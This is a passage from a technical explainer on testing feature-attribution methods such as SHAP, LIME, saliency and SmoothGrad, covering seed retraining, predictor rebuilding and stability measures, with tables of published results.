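In tabular data, shuffling the labels can also provide a threshold, since it turns every real column into noise while keeping the correlations between columns. But the threshold will be too high if the original model predicted well. Noise weights grow with the part of the target that the model can't explain, and shuffling makes the whole target unexplainable. If a linear model explained 80% of the variance, its noise weights would be about 2.2 times as large after shuffling, and weak but real features would fall below the threshold.

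### Retraining from several seeds

Two networks with the same design and data can end up with different weights, because training starts from random values and takes the data in random order. Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on Imagenette, ten classes of photographs from ImageNet. All 30 were between 87% and 89% accurate. They then divided the size of the average attribution map by the size of the variation between networks. With 30 networks, maps of random numbers would give a ratio of about 0.18.

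Averaging n networks multiplies the ratio by about √n. The last column gives the estimated number of networks needed to raise the ratio to 3, based on this rule.

| Method | Ratio for a single network | Networks needed for a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 | 61 |
| Saliency (plain gradient) | 0.59 | 26 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 | 22 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 19 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 10 |
| Grad-CAM, last layers | 2.36 | 2 |

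For saliency, the variation between networks was 70% larger than the pattern they shared. Some of this variation came from the order of the training data, since the maps still differed when every network started from the same weights. SHAP's last place doesn't make it a bad method because, as Woerl and colleagues point out, a method that describes each network precisely will also pick up the differences between networks.

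Averaging removes only chance effects that differ between networks. All the networks are trained on the same rows, so a noise column that happens to match the target in those rows may get weight in every network. Linear regression is the extreme case because it has a single solution, so retraining on the same rows leaves the noise weights unchanged. Retraining on resampled rows helps somewhat more.

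Positive and negative noise scores cancel only if the analyst averages them before taking absolute values. An average over 30 networks does not explain any single network, so it is more useful to a researcher studying a disease than to an applicant rejected on the basis of one particular model.

### When averaging over noisy inputs fails

SmoothGrad takes less computation because it keeps one network and averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. It can reduce explanation error, and works well when slopes fluctuate rapidly, as in the earlier function F = x₀ + 0.01·sin(100·x₁). Averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 reduces the slope of x₁ almost to zero and leaves the slope of x₀ at 1. But SmoothGrad can't reduce model error that comes from a constant weight on a noise column. If training has set that weight to 0.09, the slope for that column is the same in every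 noisy copy, and SmoothGrad returns 0.09.

Smoothing also did little to improve agreement between networks. Woerl and colleagues applied SmoothGrad on top of integrated gradients. On Imagenette, the ratio for ResNet18 was 0.68 with smoothing and 0.70 without it, and for the deeper ResNet101 it was 0.47 with smoothing and 0.58 without. Smoothing helped slightly on CIFAR-10. They used different samples of images for the two methods, so small differences are unreliable.

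Noise in the training data may cause a different failure. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025), in *Sampling Matters in Explanations*, fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet50 on images with added Gaussian noise and altered brightness. SmoothGrad's maps got worse, and they attribute this to the network learning to ignore the noise that SmoothGrad relies on.

This evidence is weak because it consists of example maps in a paper that proposes a rival method, and the brightness changes could also have caused the result. In the earlier test with digits and blank patches, networks trained to withstand small deliberate changes to their inputs gave cleaner gradients, so robust training doesn't always harm explanations. Still, before relying on SmoothGrad's maps, anyone who trains with added noise should compare them with plain gradients.

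### Rebuilding the model from its explanations

If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, it should be possible to predict the model's output from it. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned this idea into a test in September 2026. For SHAP and LIME, they sort the training rows into 20 bins by the value of one feature and average that feature's scores in each bin. Joining the averages gives a curve cⱼ for feature j. The rebuilt predictor is the sum of the curves:

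g(x) = constant + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + c_d(x_d)

The test score is R², the share of variance in the model's output that g reproduces on held-out rows.

The table compares SHAP and LIME with two methods that produce curves directly, using averages over 13 real datasets and four kinds of model. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the average prediction as one feature varies and the others keep their recorded values. Accumulated local effects (ALE) adds up small changes in the prediction within narrow ranges of the feature, which avoids unrealistic combinations of feature values.

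| Method | R² | R² after rescaling each curve | R² with each curve's values shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 |

The last column is a control. Shuffling keeps the size of each curve but destroys the link between feature values and effects. With shuffled curves, every method did worse than a constant prediction. Rescaling helped LIME the most, so its curves had roughly the right shape but were too small.

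SHAP's lead depended on correlated features. On five synthetic datasets with independent features, PDP was slightly better, by 0.005. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, the sum of the PDP curves is the best approximation possible with a sum of one-feature curves.

The test is limited because sums of curves can't represent interactions between features. With an XOR pair, each feature's SHAP scores average to zero at every value, so both curves are flat and even perfect SHAP scores would get an R² of zero. A low R² can therefore mean that the explanation is bad or that the model relies on interactions.

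The test measures how well the scores agree with the model, including any noise the model has fitted, so a high R² doesn't show that the scores avoid noise. A linear model's SHAP scores reproduce the model exactly, giving an R² of 1, but in the earlier linear example with 1,000 rows, about 90% of the attribution fell on noise columns. Averaging within bins also hides errors in individual rows.

Selbæk and Hammer then tested the quality measures by damaging explanations, either adding noise to the curves or shuffling them, and counting how often each measure gave the intact version a better rating. Faithfulness correlation, which checks whether the attribution scores match the change in output when groups of features are replaced, did so 98% of the time. Their own R² did so 97% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

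Complexity and sparseness, which measure how concentrated the scores are, were right only 32% and 35% of the time, worse than guessing. Added noise tends to inflate the scores of a few features at random, which makes an explanation look more focused. A short list of high scores is therefore not evidence that a method has found the predictive features.

### Stable attributions can be wrong

Max-sensitivity, which measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, was right 96% of the time in the same test. But the damage had made the curves jagged and therefore unstable. Max-sensitivity wouldn't detect an explanation that is wrong but smooth.

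Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, show how far stability and usefulness can diverge. Their reliability index is

index = 1 / (1 + average change in the explanation)

where the change may come from input noise, redundant features, retraining or the passage of time. An index of 1 means that the explanation never changes. The table compares the index over time with the R² of predictions from the features that each method ranks highest.

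| Explanation | Index over time | R² from the top features |
|---|---|---|
| The same constant scores for every input | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The average attribution, whatever the input | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Scores that depend only on the label | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Input times gradient | 0.21 | 0.87 |

The least stable explanation selected the most useful features, while the constant explanation, which is perfectly stable, selected useless ones. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient. However, the result for input times gradient suggests that stability over time isn't necessary, since a correct explanation may have to change when the inputs change.

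Their comparison of standard methods is less informative. Random scores changed less over time than those of SHAP, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and permutation importance on all three datasets in the table. The table also lists a negative change for SHAP, but the change is measured as a distance, which can't be negative, so at least some of the figures must be wrong.

The point about stability doesn't depend on those figures. In the linear example, saliency puts most of its attribution on noise columns, but it would still get a perfect stability index under input noise because a linear model's slopes don't change with the input.
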